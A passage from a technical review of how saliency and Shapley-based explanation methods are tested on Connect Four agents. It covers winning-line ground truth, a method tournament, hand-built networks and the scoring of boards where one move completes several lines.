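- FI (full information) always sees every colour.
- PI-50 (partial information) trains with up to 50% of the colours hidden.
- PI-100 trains with up to 100% hidden.

Wäldchen and colleagues measured how well each agent plays by running 1,000 games against Monte Carlo tree search, a program that chooses moves by simulating many continuations, at each of three opponent strengths. They also counted how many of the 41 moves in a game between two perfect solvers each agent rated most likely. The first row of the table shows the results for the network from Crespo's 2019 master's thesis, which they had used as their starting point.

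| Agent | Win rate, 500 simulations | Win rate, 1,000 simulations | Win rate, 2,000 simulations | Optimal moves out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crespo's network | 0.92 | 0.896 | 0.825 | 38 |
| FI | 0.972 | 0.936 | 0.91 | 39 |
| PI-50 | 0.793 | 0.66 | 0.497 | 39 |
| PI-100 | 0.684 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 29 |

Training with hidden colours makes the agent play worse. With 1,000 games, the standard error of a win rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, so the gap between FI and PI-50 isn't noise. One likely reason is that PI-50 rarely practised with every colour visible, only about one time in ten on boards with about 20 pieces. The two agents hardly differ in their count of optimal moves, but that count comes from a single game. Wäldchen and colleagues add that none of them managed to beat PI-50, which they chose for their main comparison of methods. For the winning-line test, an agent only needs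 to see a win in one move.

They also checked that seeing more colours helps, since an agent that usually sees half of them might play worse when it sees them all. The results of FI and PI-50 got steadily worse, with small exceptions, as the researchers hid more colours. FI was the strongest with all colours visible but fell to about the level of random play, since it had never encountered hidden colours. PI-50 still did somewhat better than random play with every colour hidden. PI-100, however, lasted slightly longer against a perfect solver when it saw fewer colours, although its win rates against the other opponents fell.

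### The policy as a characteristic function

An agent trained in this way can serve directly as the characteristic function v from the first section. Let s be the full board, s(S) the same board with only the colours in S visible, and a* the column that the network rates most likely on s. Then:

v(S) = P(a* | s(S))

The column a* stays fixed while the visible colours change. When no colours are visible, v is the probability the network gives a* from the layout alone, which need not be zero. Wäldchen and colleagues define a second function from the network's estimate of the game's result, but they use the policy because it determines the moves.

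PI-100 seems ideal for computing Shapley values because its training program drew boards in almost exactly the way the Shapley value requires. When pieces appear in a random order, the number of pieces before a given one is equally likely to be anything from zero to d − 1, and all sets of the same size are equally likely. PI-50 was not trained on boards with most of the colours hidden, so it can supply only partial Shapley values, which leave those boards out.

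Wäldchen and colleagues found that PI-100 is unreliable on the boards that set it apart, those with more than half of the colours hidden. Its output becomes essentially random in many of these positions. They suggest that the best move is ill-defined when so few colours are visible, and that the training did not push the network strongly enough to spread its probability evenly.

The training parameters make this plausible. PPO includes an entropy term that rewards the network for spreading its probability across columns, but its weight here was only 0.01. Seven equally likely columns have an entropy of ln 7, or about 1.95, so an even spread improves the training objective by at most about 0.02, while a win is worth 1. If several columns look about equally good, the network can favour one arbitrarily with almost no penalty.

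An evenly spread output would have been harmless, because v would have stayed near 1/7 until the network received relevant information, and the pieces revealed before then would have received almost no credit. With an arbitrary output, v can jump when an irrelevant piece is revealed, and the Shapley value averages these jumps into the scores.

A policy's output can also differ from the average defined earlier. Suppose the network sees two line pieces and the third is equally likely to be red or blue. If the network would play the column only when the third piece is red, averaging over the two complete boards gives the column a probability of about 50%. A player trained to win has no reason to split its choice evenly. It will play the column nearly always if the gamble is worth taking and nearly never if it isn't, so a small change in what it sees can change v a lot.

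Wäldchen and colleagues propose Q-learning as a remedy, even if it makes the agent play slightly worse. Q-learning trains a network to predict the value of each move. This task stays well defined when almost all of the input is hidden, because the network can still predict roughly a 50% chance of winning. For classifiers, they suggest adding an "I don't know" answer that scores better than a wrong answer during training. They tested neither proposal. A larger entropy weight would be simpler to try, but it might make the agent less decisive on boards where one column clearly wins.

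### Replacing the trained network with a known one

We can never be fully certain what information a trained network uses. One way to avoid this uncertainty is to replace the network with a short program that applies the rule directly, outputting 1 for a column if a piece there completes a line and 0 otherwise. The ground truth from the rule is then also the ground truth for the model.

Even this program needs a convention for hidden colours. If it treats a hidden piece as not red, it behaves like the idealised player from the first section, and every piece in the line gets credit. If it averages over all colourings that fit the counts, hiding a single piece never changes the output, so single-piece removal gives every piece a score of zero. The tester should state the convention along with the results.

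The bigger drawback is that the program has no layers or weights. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make this point about earlier work by Guidotti, who built classifiers from rules. Such classifiers work only with explanation methods that need just inputs and outputs. Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP require a network, so the program can't be used to test them.

Models whose workings are known can help test explanation methods that rely on inputs and outputs. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tested five methods on 2,000 generated formulas, each a sum of terms whose contributions could be calculated. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, came closest to the true contributions, but all five methods became less accurate as the terms combined more features. This matters for Connect Four because a winning line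 combines three features.

Carmichael and Scheirer also trained models with this additive form, which add up the outputs of small networks that each take a few features as input. In Connect Four, each of the 69 possible winning lines could have its own small network. Training would still set the weights, but a tester could read off what each line contributed to a column's score. The tester still wouldn't know how much each of the three pieces within a line contributed, and the model would be rather unlike the networks people usually want to explain.

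The other option is to build an ordinary network and set its weights by hand. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, did this for an image classifier made of AND, OR and NOT operations. They argue that adjusting weights by hand is easier than designing training data that would force a network to use the intended features. In their network, an AND neuron adds its two inputs and subtracts 1, so it reaches 1 only when both inputs are 1. To derive the ground truth, they trace influence back from the output. An AND passes its full influence to both inputs, while an OR divides it among the active ones. (The division is a convention, which becomes important when one move completes two lines.)

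The same idea carries over to Connect Four. A neuron that detects one way for Red to win could compute:

ReLU( r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + f − g − 3 )

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Each r is 1 if the input shows a red piece in that cell of the line, f is 1 if the fourth cell is free, and g is 1 if the cell below it is also free (g is always 0 on the bottom row). The neuron outputs 1 when Red can complete the line immediately and 0 otherwise. The network needs 213 such neurons for Red, with four for each of the 48 horizontal and diagonal lines and one for each of the 21 vertical lines, where only the top cell can be missing. Unlike the short program, this network has gradients and layers, so every method can run on it.

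Building a network by hand also has drawbacks. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that they traded realism for a known answer, and the exact wiring can affect the results. *XAI-Units* pairs hand-built networks with trained ones for the same tasks. In a task where some features cancel others, the average error of DeepLIFT, a method that modifies backpropagation, was 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.061 on the trained one. *XAI-Units* attributes this difference to the hand-set weights, which push gradients to zero, while a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many neurons. Multiplying the gradient by the input produced an error of 3.287 on a hand-built OR network and 0.066 on a trained one. In most other cases the methods did worse on the trained networks, which is to be expected if those networks had learned their tasks imperfectly.

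Zhang and colleagues therefore treat success on a hand-built network as necessary but not sufficient. A method that fails there isn't reliable for all networks of that type, but one that passes may still fail on a trained network. In Connect Four it would make sense to test a method on both kinds of network. If it finds the line on several differently wired hand-built networks but misses it on PI-50, it is worth checking whether PI-50 uses the line before blaming the method.

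## What the Connect Four experiments found

Wäldchen and colleagues compared explanation methods by their hit counts in the winning-line test and by their results in a tournament against each other. In the tournament, each method chose which half of the colours PI-50 could see before a move. DeepShap and Guided Backpropagation did well in both. Plain gradients were good at finding the line but only average at winning games, while the Frank-Wolfe method won games but was poor at finding the line.

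The researchers used existing software with its recommended settings for most of the methods, but they adapted Shapley sampling and Frank-Wolfe to an agent that can play with colours hidden.

### Shapley values from mostly visible boards

In half of the orders that the Shapley value averages over, piece i appears while most of the colours are still hidden. Partial Shapley values leave those orders out, because PI-50 never trained on such boards:

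φᵢ(h) = (1/d!) · Σ over all orders π with at least (1 − h)·d pieces before i of [ v(pieces before i in π, plus i) − v(pieces before i in π) ]

Here d is the number of pieces and h is the largest share of the colours that may be hidden. Setting h to 1 gives the ordinary Shapley value, and setting it to 0.5 keeps PI-50 on boards like those it trained on. (Wäldchen and colleagues print the condition with h in place of 1 − h. The two agree at 0.5, but at h = 1 the printed version would leave no orders at all.)

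Partial values keep three of the four properties that define the Shapley value. The one they lose is efficiency, the property that the scores add up to the difference between showing everything and showing nothing. For the idealised player from the first section, the full Shapley value of each line piece is 1/3. On a board with 20 pieces and h = 0.5, the partial value of each is 0.298, and the three add up to 0.895 instead of 1. The missing 0.105 comes from the orders in which all three line pieces are among the first ten to appear. If v is 0 until half of the colours are visible and 1 from then on, every piece scores 0, although the difference between showing everything and showing nothing is 1.

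This does not affect the hit count, which depends only on the ranking. But leaving out the early orders also changes how pieces compare with each other. Suppose a player chooses a column whenever either of two pieces is visible. The full Shapley value gives each piece 1/2, but on the 20-piece board the partial value is only 0.118, because the other piece has usually appeared by the time half of the colours are visible. Partial values therefore favour pieces that are required together for a decision over pieces that can replace each other. This helps when the answer is a single line, because all three of its pieces are required.

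There are far too many orders to go through, so the researchers sampled them at random. They took the number of samples from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average:

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

This many samples keep the error within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With both set to 0.01, N is about 26,500. But the formula assumes that each sampled number lies in an interval of length 1, and a piece's contribution can range from −1 to 1 because it can lower the probability of the move as well as raise it. Doubling the interval's length quadruples the number of samples needed, to about 106,000. With 26,500 samples, the error bound is 0.02 instead of 0.01. This probably made little difference to the results, because if a network relies on the line, the pieces in the line should score around 0.3 and the others near 0.

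On smaller boards, sampling isn't even necessary. An equivalent formula for the Shapley value sums over all sets S of other pieces instead of over orders:

φᵢ = (1/d) · Σ over all S without i of [ v(S plus i) − v(S) ] / C(d−1, |S|)

The version in the introduction to the 2022 paper lacks the factor 1/d, which makes every score d times too large but leaves the ranking unchanged. With 20 pieces, computing exact partial values would take 616,666 runs of the network, one for each set that shows at least half of the colours. Drawing 26,500 samples separately for every piece takes about 1.06 million runs, since each sample compares two boards. But the number of sets doubles with each additional piece, so sampling soon takes fewer runs.

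### Searching for a small set that keeps the move

The Frank-Wolfe method looks for something close to a minimal sufficient set. The tester picks a limit k, and the method searches for the set S of at most k pieces that minimises

(v(all pieces) − v(S))²

If this reaches 0, the network is as confident in its move with those colours as with the whole board.

Trying every set is easy for k = 3, since there are only 1,140 ways to choose three pieces out of 20. For k = 10 there are 184,756. Wäldchen and colleagues avoid the search through sets by allowing pieces to be partly visible. Each piece gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights may add up to at most k. A red piece with a weight of 0.4 appears in the red channel as 0.4 instead of 1. The objective now changes smoothly with the weights, which allows a gradient to guide the search:

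1. Compute how the objective would change with a small change in each weight.
2. Find the set of at most k pieces that looks best to show in full, judging by this gradient.
3. Move the current weights part of the way towards that set.
4. Repeat, for 50 rounds in all.

The final weights are the saliency map. The procedure is much faster than Shapley sampling, but its partly coloured boards are off-manifold inputs. With k = 3, for example, the search could settle on six pieces with a weight of 0.5 each, and the network might choose the right column on that board but a wrong one when shown any three of the six in full colour. The researchers ran into this problem when they showed only the k highest-weighted pieces and hid the rest. The network sometimes changed its move, although it had almost always kept it on the partly coloured board.

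Small values of k cause another problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. Showing three of 20 colours hides 85% of them, but PI-50 was trained with at most 50% hidden. Even an exhaustive search through all 1,140 sets of three would have this problem.

Large values of k have a different weakness, because the objective doesn't reward leaving a piece out while there is room under the limit, and many weights usually end up at the maximum of 1. If ten pieces, including the whole line, share the top score, choosing among them at random yields 0.9 line pieces on average, no better than the own-colour guess.

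### Which methods found the line

Partial Shapley sampling placed at least two of the line pieces in its top three on at least 75% of the boards, far above the own-colour baseline of 18% for a board with 20 pieces. Chance could come close only if most of the games were very short, and Wäldchen and colleagues don't report game lengths.

The best setting was PI-50 with h = 0.5. Continuing down to boards with no visible colours gave worse results, both for PI-50 and for PI-100, which had trained on such boards. The full Shapley value ranks the line pieces first for the idealised player, so the worse results must come from how the real networks behave when very few colours are visible, not from the formula. For PI-100, the researchers traced the problem to the nearly random outputs described in the previous section.

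Frank-Wolfe was generally worse than Shapley sampling. With a small k, it found either the whole line or none of it more often than with a large k. According to the researchers, it often picked pieces that led the network to the right column for a reason other than the winning line. The ground truth is therefore less certain when several reasons support a move. With a large k, ties brought the results closer to the average.

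The researchers then ran the same test on the standard methods. DeepShap, Gradient, LRP and Guided Backpropagation all found the line pieces far more often than Shapley sampling did. The researchers call the gap severe but show it only in a bar chart, with no exact counts in the text. Their description of the gap doesn't cover SmoothGrad or DeepTaylor, which is closely related to LRP.

This result is surprising because Shapley sampling was supposed to be the sound method. With h = 0.5, it uses only boards of the kind PI-50 was trained on, and none of the other four methods does.

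Wäldchen and colleagues attribute the unstable outputs to boards with little information. That explains the poor results at h = 1 but not the defeat at h = 0.5, where PI-50 always receives at least half of the colours. Half may still be too little for a stable choice. If ten of 20 colours are visible, the chance that they include all three line pieces is only 10.5%. On most such boards the network cannot determine whether the column wins, so its output may depend heavily on unrelated pieces, and partial Shapley values include those effects.

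The network's ability to infer hidden colours could also contribute. When only a few pieces are still hidden, PI-50 may already have inferred from the counts that one of them is red. Revealing a line piece then adds little, so that piece gets a lower score. Gradients avoid this problem because they start from the full board.

A simpler explanation is that gradients are well suited to immediate wins. The hand-built neuron from the previous section is active only when all three line pieces are present. Its gradient is 1 for each of them and 0 for every other piece, so it identifies the line exactly. If PI-50 has learned to detect wins in a similar way, a single backward pass will find the line without hiding anything. Much of the gradient's success would then come from the kind of move tested, and there would be little reason to expect it to do as well on moves that don't complete a line.

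DeepShap's result is odd for a different reason, because the method is designed to approximate Shapley values quickly, yet it was much better at identifying the winning line than direct estimates of those values. Wäldchen and colleagues hope someone will prove that it approximates them well for networks trained on real-world data. But the two methods' results here differ too much for both to be close to the same Shapley values. DeepShap compares the activity in each layer with baseline values instead of hiding colours, so it is probably approximating the Shapley values of a different characteristic function. Its high hit count is a reason to use it to find winning lines, but not evidence that it approximates the Shapley values of PI-50's policy.

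### The tournament

Both sides in the tournament use the same player, PI-50. Only the method that chooses what the player sees differs. Each turn has three steps:

1. The method receives the full board and scores every piece for the move that PI-50 considers most likely.
2. A program reveals the colours of the highest-scored half of the pieces, rounded up, and hides the others.
3. PI-50 sees only this board and draws its move at random according to its probabilities.

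PI-50 has no memory, so it can't use colours it saw on earlier turns. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, PI-50 blocks a threat in the second column when it sees all the colours. When LRP or random scores select which colours it sees, it moves elsewhere and the opponent can win.

Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. For comparison, the researchers included random scores and an opponent that always sees the full board. The win rates below come from Wäldchen and colleagues' slides for the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. The last column is each method's average against the seven others, excluding the full-board opponent.

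| Method | Against the full board | Against Gradient | Against Random | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 25.4% | 57.9% | 86.1% | 63.4% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 29.4% | 58.7% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| DeepShap | 26.3% | 57.3% | 87.1% | 62.3% |
| Gradient | 21.7% | – | 81.9% | 54.0% |
| DeepTaylor | 22.6% | 49.7% | 80.5% | 53.5% |
| LRP | 16.7% | 48.7% | 81.0% | 51.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 11.3% | 31.4% | 67.6% | 34.1% |
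| Random | 6.5% | 18.1% | – | 18.7% |

The top three methods won between 49.6% and 50.3% of their games against each other, so the differences between them are well within sampling error. They won 57% to 62% of their games against Gradient, DeepTaylor and LRP, which is a real lead. The differences within that middle group are mostly too small to interpret. SmoothGrad is clearly the worst method, though still much better than random scores. The researchers suggest it does poorly because the altered boards it averages over aren't valid positions.

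Even the best methods lost about three quarters of their games against an opponent that saw the full board, so hiding half of the colours weakens play considerably however well a method chooses them. The choice still matters a lot, since random scores won only 6.5% of their games. PI-50 can still make illegal moves because it samples its moves from its probabilities, but these occurred in at most 6% of the games in any pairing, too rarely to account for the ranking.

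Shapley sampling didn't take part in the tournament. At hundreds of thousands of network runs per move, it would have been very slow.

### Why the two rankings disagree

Gradient finds far more line pieces than Shapley sampling, which finds more than Frank-Wolfe. In the tournament, however, Frank-Wolfe beats Gradient in 58.7% of games. A method could do well in one test and badly in the other for at least three reasons.

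The winning-line test covers only the winning move, and a game has at most one. Tournament results depend on moves throughout the game, so a method also has to help PI-50 block threats, build its own lines and avoid blunders in the opening. Gradient's advantage on immediate wins helps little in games that PI-50 loses before reaching one.

The two measures also differ in that the hit count depends on the top three pieces in the ranking, while the tournament reveals the top half. On a board with 20 pieces, a method that ranks the line pieces fourth, fifth and sixth gets no hits, but PI-50 still receives the entire line and can win. Similarly, a tie among ten pieces severely lowers Frank-Wolfe's hit count but does not hurt its tournament result when the program reveals exactly those ten.

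The third reason is that the two tests measure success differently. The winning-line test checks whether a method finds the pieces that make the move correct under the rules, while in the tournament any set of colours is good if it leads PI-50 to a good move. Frank-Wolfe has an unusual advantage in the tournament because it searches directly for colours that preserve the network's choice, which is almost exactly what the tournament measures. DeepShap and Guided Backpropagation have no such objective, so it is impressive that they match Frank-Wolfe.

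This advantage is also a reason for caution about the tournament, which Wäldchen and colleagues designed to avoid the problem of the bird's head. Training PI-50 on boards with half of the colours hidden removes the most obvious opportunity for that problem, but those colours were hidden at random, and an optimiser doesn't select at random. Among the 184,756 ways to show ten colours out of 20, a few may push PI-50 towards the right column through some quirk of its weights. Frank-Wolfe could find one of these and win games with it, although the visible pieces would explain nothing to a person.

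One could test for this by giving the selected colours to a second network trained separately with the same settings. Colours that contain a real reason for the move should help both networks, while those that rely on a quirk of PI-50 should help only PI-50. If Frank-Wolfe's win rate fell much further than DeepShap's with the second network, its place in the top group would be partly due to such quirks.

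The hit count is therefore more relevant to finding which pieces justify a winning move, and the tournament to finding which information is enough for the network to play well. A single ranking of the methods would hide the disagreement between these results.

### How far the results carry

DeepShap and Guided Backpropagation have the strongest case because they did well by both standards. But all the tournament results come from a single trained network, PI-50. A thousand games per pairing make the win rates precise for that network, but they don't show how much the ranking would change if it were retrained from a different random start. The ranking may also depend on the network's design. For example, Guided Backpropagation changes how gradients pass through ReLU units, which PI-50 uses in nearly every layer.

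Wäldchen and colleagues also don't report a test on an untrained network. A network with random weights has no information about winning lines, so a method that explains the network should score no better than chance. A method that still found the line would be responding to patterns on the board. This control would take little compute on the same 500 boards and would be especially useful for the methods that modify backpropagation.

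In their slides, Wäldchen and colleagues say that the approach works so far only for certain abstract games, and that extending it to real-world tasks with large and redundant inputs is challenging. They recommend using it mainly to evaluate saliency methods. A ranking of these methods from Connect Four may not hold even for other board games. For example, *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* compared saliency methods on the game of Breakthrough and found some more applicable than others.

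Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment as of October 2026, though *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) both cite it. The separate Connect Four project at ML2R had the same basic idea, but its public description contains no results that could confirm or contradict the ranking.

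Other work on explaining Connect Four players has had different goals. Lürig (2022), in *Learning Machine Learning with a Game*, combined LIME with a player modelled on AlphaZero, which uses a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Running LIME on the whole search would have been too slow for an interactive program, so he fitted a linear model to the boards that the network had already evaluated during the search. These boards are real positions, which avoids off-manifold inputs. But pieces never leave the board in Connect Four, so every continuation contains all the pieces of the current position. If the linear model is fitted only to continuations, it can't separate the effect of the line pieces from that of the others, and the method would need changes before the winning-line test could be applied to it.

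*State2Explanation* (2023) tested explanations of Connect Four moves on people. One group received no information about the agent's move, and others received the move alone, the move with its estimated value, or an explanation in terms of game concepts. The concepts came either from experts or from the system under test. Explanations from the system helped participants improve their scores. Measuring this benefit is closer to the purpose of explanations, but it doesn't establish whether an explanation is true of the network.

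Research on video games also has few known answers against which to test explanations. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) reviews earlier saliency maps for agents that play Atari games and finds that Greydanus and colleagues verified theirs in only one case, where they had inserted the relevant feature themselves. Nikulin and colleagues compared theirs with the eye movements of human players, which show what people look at but not what the network computes. The paper proposes a fully specified, differentiable version of the Atari console so that researchers can check explanation methods against a known mechanism. Gradient methods can run on it, as they can on the hand-built Connect Four network, but it is far more complex than a detector for lines of four.

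## When one move completes several lines

The winning-line test compares a method's three highest-scored pieces with a ground-truth mask, which on most boards also holds three pieces. However, a single move can complete several lines, as Wäldchen and colleagues note in a one-sentence footnote. They count every piece that forms a line of four with the winning move as ground truth, so on these boards the mask holds more than three pieces, but they still check only three.

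A small change to the original 20-piece board produces an example. The blue piece in column 6, row 1 and the red piece in column 7, row 1 have swapped places:

```
6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4   .  .  R  .  R  .  .
3   .  R  B  *  B  R  .
2   B  B  R  R  R  B  B
1   B  R  B  B  R  R  B
    1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

Red still wins in column 4, but the move now completes two diagonals. Line A rises through row 1 of column 2, row 2 of column 3 and row 4 of column 5. Line B falls through row 4 of column 3, row 2 of column 5 and row 1 of column 6. The lines share only the new piece, so the mask contains six of the ten red pieces. Either line alone would have won.

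Wäldchen and colleagues don't report how many of their 500 boards were like this, and there seems to be no published figure for Connect Four games in general. The frequency probably depends on how well the players play. Lines in different directions can share only the landing square, so one of them must have needed only that square before Red placed the last of the other six pieces. If the landing square had been playable at that point, Red could have won immediately. Players who never miss a win therefore produce two separate lines only when the landing square sits above an empty cell while the threats build up. The board above includes a mistake, because all ten red pieces were in place and column 4 was open when Blue last moved, but Blue played elsewhere.

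Overlapping lines can arise more quickly. With red pieces in columns 2, 3 and 6 of the bottom row, Red has no winning move. If Red then adds a piece in column 5, a red piece in column 4 would complete two lines, one across columns 2 to 5 and the other across columns 3 to 6.

### AND within a line, OR between lines

The rule for column 4 is a small piece of logic. Red wins if a₁ AND a₂ AND a₃ are red, OR if b₁ AND b₂ AND b₃ are red. Suppose the idealised player from the first section chooses the column exactly when it can see every piece of at least one line. Its characteristic function is:

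v(S) = [S contains A] + [S contains B] − [S contains A and B]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The last bracket stops a board with both lines from counting as 2.

This form makes the Shapley values simple to calculate. A bracket that needs m pieces gives each of them 1/m, because each is equally likely to appear last. A piece's Shapley value is the sum of its shares from all the brackets.

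With a single line there is only one bracket. Each piece gets 1/3, and single-piece removal gives each piece 1, as before.

With two separate lines, each of the six pieces gets 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6. Removal gives all six a score of 0, because hiding any one of them leaves the other line intact. The other 14 pieces also score 0, so the removal map is blank even though the player relies only on those six pieces.

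Five in a row is a mixture of the two. If Red has pieces in columns 2, 3, 5 and 6 of the bottom row and plays column 4, the move completes two lines, one from column 2 to 5 and the other from column 3 to 6. The inner pieces, in columns 3 and 5, belong to both lines, while the outer pieces belong to one each. An inner piece gets 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 5/12, and an outer piece gets 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Removal gives an inner piece 1, because hiding it breaks both lines, and an outer piece 0, because hiding it leaves one line intact.

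| What the move completes | Single-piece removal | Shapley value | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 1 for each of three pieces | 1/3 each | 1 |
| Two separate lines | 0 for each of six pieces | 1/6 each | 2 |
| Five in a row | 1 for inner, 0 for outer pieces | 5/12 for inner, 1/12 for outer pieces | 2 |

The minimal sufficient sets are the easiest of these to read. For two separate lines, they are line A and line B. For five in a row, each set consists of both inner pieces and one outer piece.

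The blank map also occurs outside games. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes it for graph neural networks, whose inputs are networks of connected nodes, such as molecules. If either of two patterns is enough to put a graph in a class, and a graph contains both, removing only one does not change the output.

Deletion tests have the same weakness. A map passes if hiding the features it highlights lowers the output. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) shows a photograph in which the highlighted region and everything outside it each lead to the correct prediction. That map scores poorly on a deletion test, even though the region it highlights is a valid reason for the prediction. In Connect Four, a map that highlights exactly line A would also fail, because with line A hidden the idealised player still sees line B and plays column 4.

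Removal fails here because it only tests whether a single piece is indispensable. To stop the win, a tester has to hide at least one piece from each line. Trying every pair on a 20-piece board takes 190 runs of the network, far fewer than Shapley sampling needs. For the idealised player, exactly nine pairs bring the output down to 0. Each contains one piece from line A and one from line B, so together they reveal both lines. With a real network, it would be wise to hide two blue pieces as well, in case the output depends on how many pieces of each colour are on the board.

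### Gradients depend on how the network joins the lines

A gradient requires a rule that also covers fractions of a piece. The multilinear extension of the rule is one natural choice. It gives the probability that the player sees a complete line if each piece is visible independently, with its own probability:

f = a₁a₂a₃ + b₁b₂b₃ − a₁a₂a₃b₁b₂b₃

The derivative with respect to a₁ is a₂a₃(1 − b₁b₂b₃), which is 0 when every piece is visible. All six line pieces therefore get a gradient of 0. The gradient must match the effect of removing a piece because f is linear in each variable, so its slope at the full board equals the drop in f from hiding the piece entirely.

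A neural network can extend the same rule in other ways. Suppose it contains one hand-built detector neuron for line A and one for line B, like those in the section on training, and both output 1. The gradient then depends on the next layer:

- If the layer adds the two outputs, all six pieces get a gradient of 1.
- If it adds them and caps the sum at 1, all six get 0.
- If it takes the larger output, computed as A + ReLU(B − A), the ReLU sits exactly at its corner. Most software sets the slope there to 0, so the pieces of line A get 1 and those of line B get 0.

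The capped network and the one that takes the larger output agree on every real board, but the capped network gives a blank map and the other shows only line A. Plain gradients were good at finding the line in the Connect Four experiments, but we can't tell from this how they did on boards with two lines.

Hand-built networks don't determine what value each piece should get either. Brandt and colleagues' convention for an OR would give each of the six pieces 1/2, but the rules of Connect Four don't require it.

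In a trained network the scores will rarely be exactly 0. Suppose a network adds 5 to the score of column 4 for each complete line, leaves the other six columns at 0, and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. Column 4 then gets 96.1% with one line and 99.97% with two. Hiding a line piece lowers that probability by 82 percentage points if there is one line, but by only 3.9 points if there are two. With two lines, the line pieces still rank above pieces that have no effect, but they rank below any unrelated piece that shifts the probability by 4 points, and a real network has plenty of such small effects.

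### Partial Shapley values drift towards removal

Shapley values can handle two lines because they include orders in which the other line is still incomplete. Partial Shapley values leave out many of those orders, so the pieces lose part of their credit.

On a large board the effect is easy to calculate. Let every piece appear at a random time between 0 and 1, so that at time t each of the others is visible with probability t. A piece in a single line completes it if the other two pieces are already visible, which has probability t². With two separate lines, the other line must also still be incomplete, so the probability is t²(1 − t³). If at least a share s of the board has to be visible (s is 1 − h in the earlier notation), averaging over the permitted times gives:

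piece in a single line: (1 − s³)/3

piece in one of two separate lines: (1 − s³)²/6

The same calculation for five in a row fills the last two columns of this table:

| Least share of the board visible | Single line | Two separate lines | Five in a row, inner piece | Five in a row, outer piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 0.292 | 0.128 | 0.349 | 0.057 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.004 |

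A piece in a single line starts with twice the score of a piece in one of two separate lines, and has more than seven times the score when at least 90% of the board is visible.

All the scores shrink partly because Wäldchen and colleagues divide by the number of all orders, including those they leave out. Dividing by the number of orders kept removes this effect. The single-line score then rises from 0.33 to 0.58 and 0.90, approaching the removal score of 1. The score with two separate lines rises from 0.17 to 0.26, then falls to 0.12, approaching 0. At the extreme, only the orders in which the piece comes last remain, and the partial Shapley value is exactly the removal score divided by the number of pieces.

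None of this would change the ranking on a given board for the idealised player, because the six line pieces remain tied above 14 pieces with a score of 0. The margin matters for a real network, though. On a 20-piece board with at least half of the colours visible, the exact partial values are 0.298 for a single line and 0.132 for two separate lines. If unstable outputs give some unrelated pieces a score of 0.15, those pieces would rank above the pieces in the two lines but below those in the single line.

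The setting h = 0.5, which gave the best results with all boards pooled, may therefore not be the best one for boards with two lines.

### Four ways to score such a board

A tester can count the union of all lines, compare the map with the best-matching single line, require all lines, or exclude the board.

Wäldchen and colleagues use the union of the lines. Its main problem is that a method scores three out of three for picking two pieces from line A and one from line B, although these three pieces don't show a win. Of the 20 ways to choose three of the six line pieces, 18 mix the two lines like this. A method that gives all six pieces the same score, as the Shapley value does, will pick a complete line only one time in ten if the tester breaks ties at random.

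A union also contains more than is needed to justify the move. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) describes a similar problem with a popular benchmark whose ground-truth explanation is a house-shaped pattern. The square or the triangle inside the house led to the correct prediction almost as reliably, so the paper proposes searching for the most compact pattern that works and using that as the ground truth.

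Scoring against a single line avoids the mixtures, but the tester can't simply pick one line in advance. When there are several valid answers, comparing an explanation with only one of them can make it look worse than it is. *GNNInterpreter* (2022), following earlier work by Faber and colleagues, calls this the redundant evidence pitfall.

The usual remedy is to compare the map with every valid answer and keep the best result. In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) do this using the Jaccard index, the number of features that the map and the answer share divided by the number that appear in either. In their dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, a carbon ring with either of two chemical groups is a valid answer. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, also keep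 the best result, but use AUROC and a longer list of answers. If a molecule contains the relevant group twice, they accept the first copy, the second, or both.

Whether the list of valid answers includes "both" can greatly change a method's score. Suppose a method selects all six line pieces on the board above. If the only valid answers are line A and line B, the method's Jaccard index is 3/6 = 0.5. A selection of two pieces from line A and one from line B also scores 0.5, since it shares two pieces with line A out of four in total. A map that shows both lines in full would therefore score no better than one that shows neither in full. Adding the union of the two lines to the list raises the full map's score to 1 and leaves the mixture's at 0.5.

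Using only the union would cause the opposite problem for AUROC. A map that highlights line A perfectly and gives everything else 0 would score 0.75, because the pieces of line B tie with the irrelevant ones. With all three answers on the list, it scores 1.

Requiring all lines makes sense if the explanation is supposed to list every reason. *Less is More* (2024) comes close to this for images. It treats an explanation as a set of maps and gives each expert-marked feature the score of the map that overlaps it best. If two Connect Four lines were scored this way and the results averaged, a method that shows only line A would get half of the full score. That seems harsh for a method that searches for minimal sufficient sets, because it is correct to stop after finding one reason. *Less is More* also points out that adding maps would most likely raise the score, so a tester has to limit their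 number.

The last option is to exclude boards where one move completes several lines. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) makes a similar exclusion in a task where a network predicts how many steps separate a node from the nearest infected one. The correct explanation is the shortest path of infection, and the paper keeps only nodes for which that path is unique. Among those nodes, its exact search recovered 99.07% of the paths, against 91.12% for an existing approximate method. The comparison is clean, but it doesn't test how either method handles two equally short paths. In Connect Four, exclusion would discard the boards on which removal and the Shapley value disagree most.

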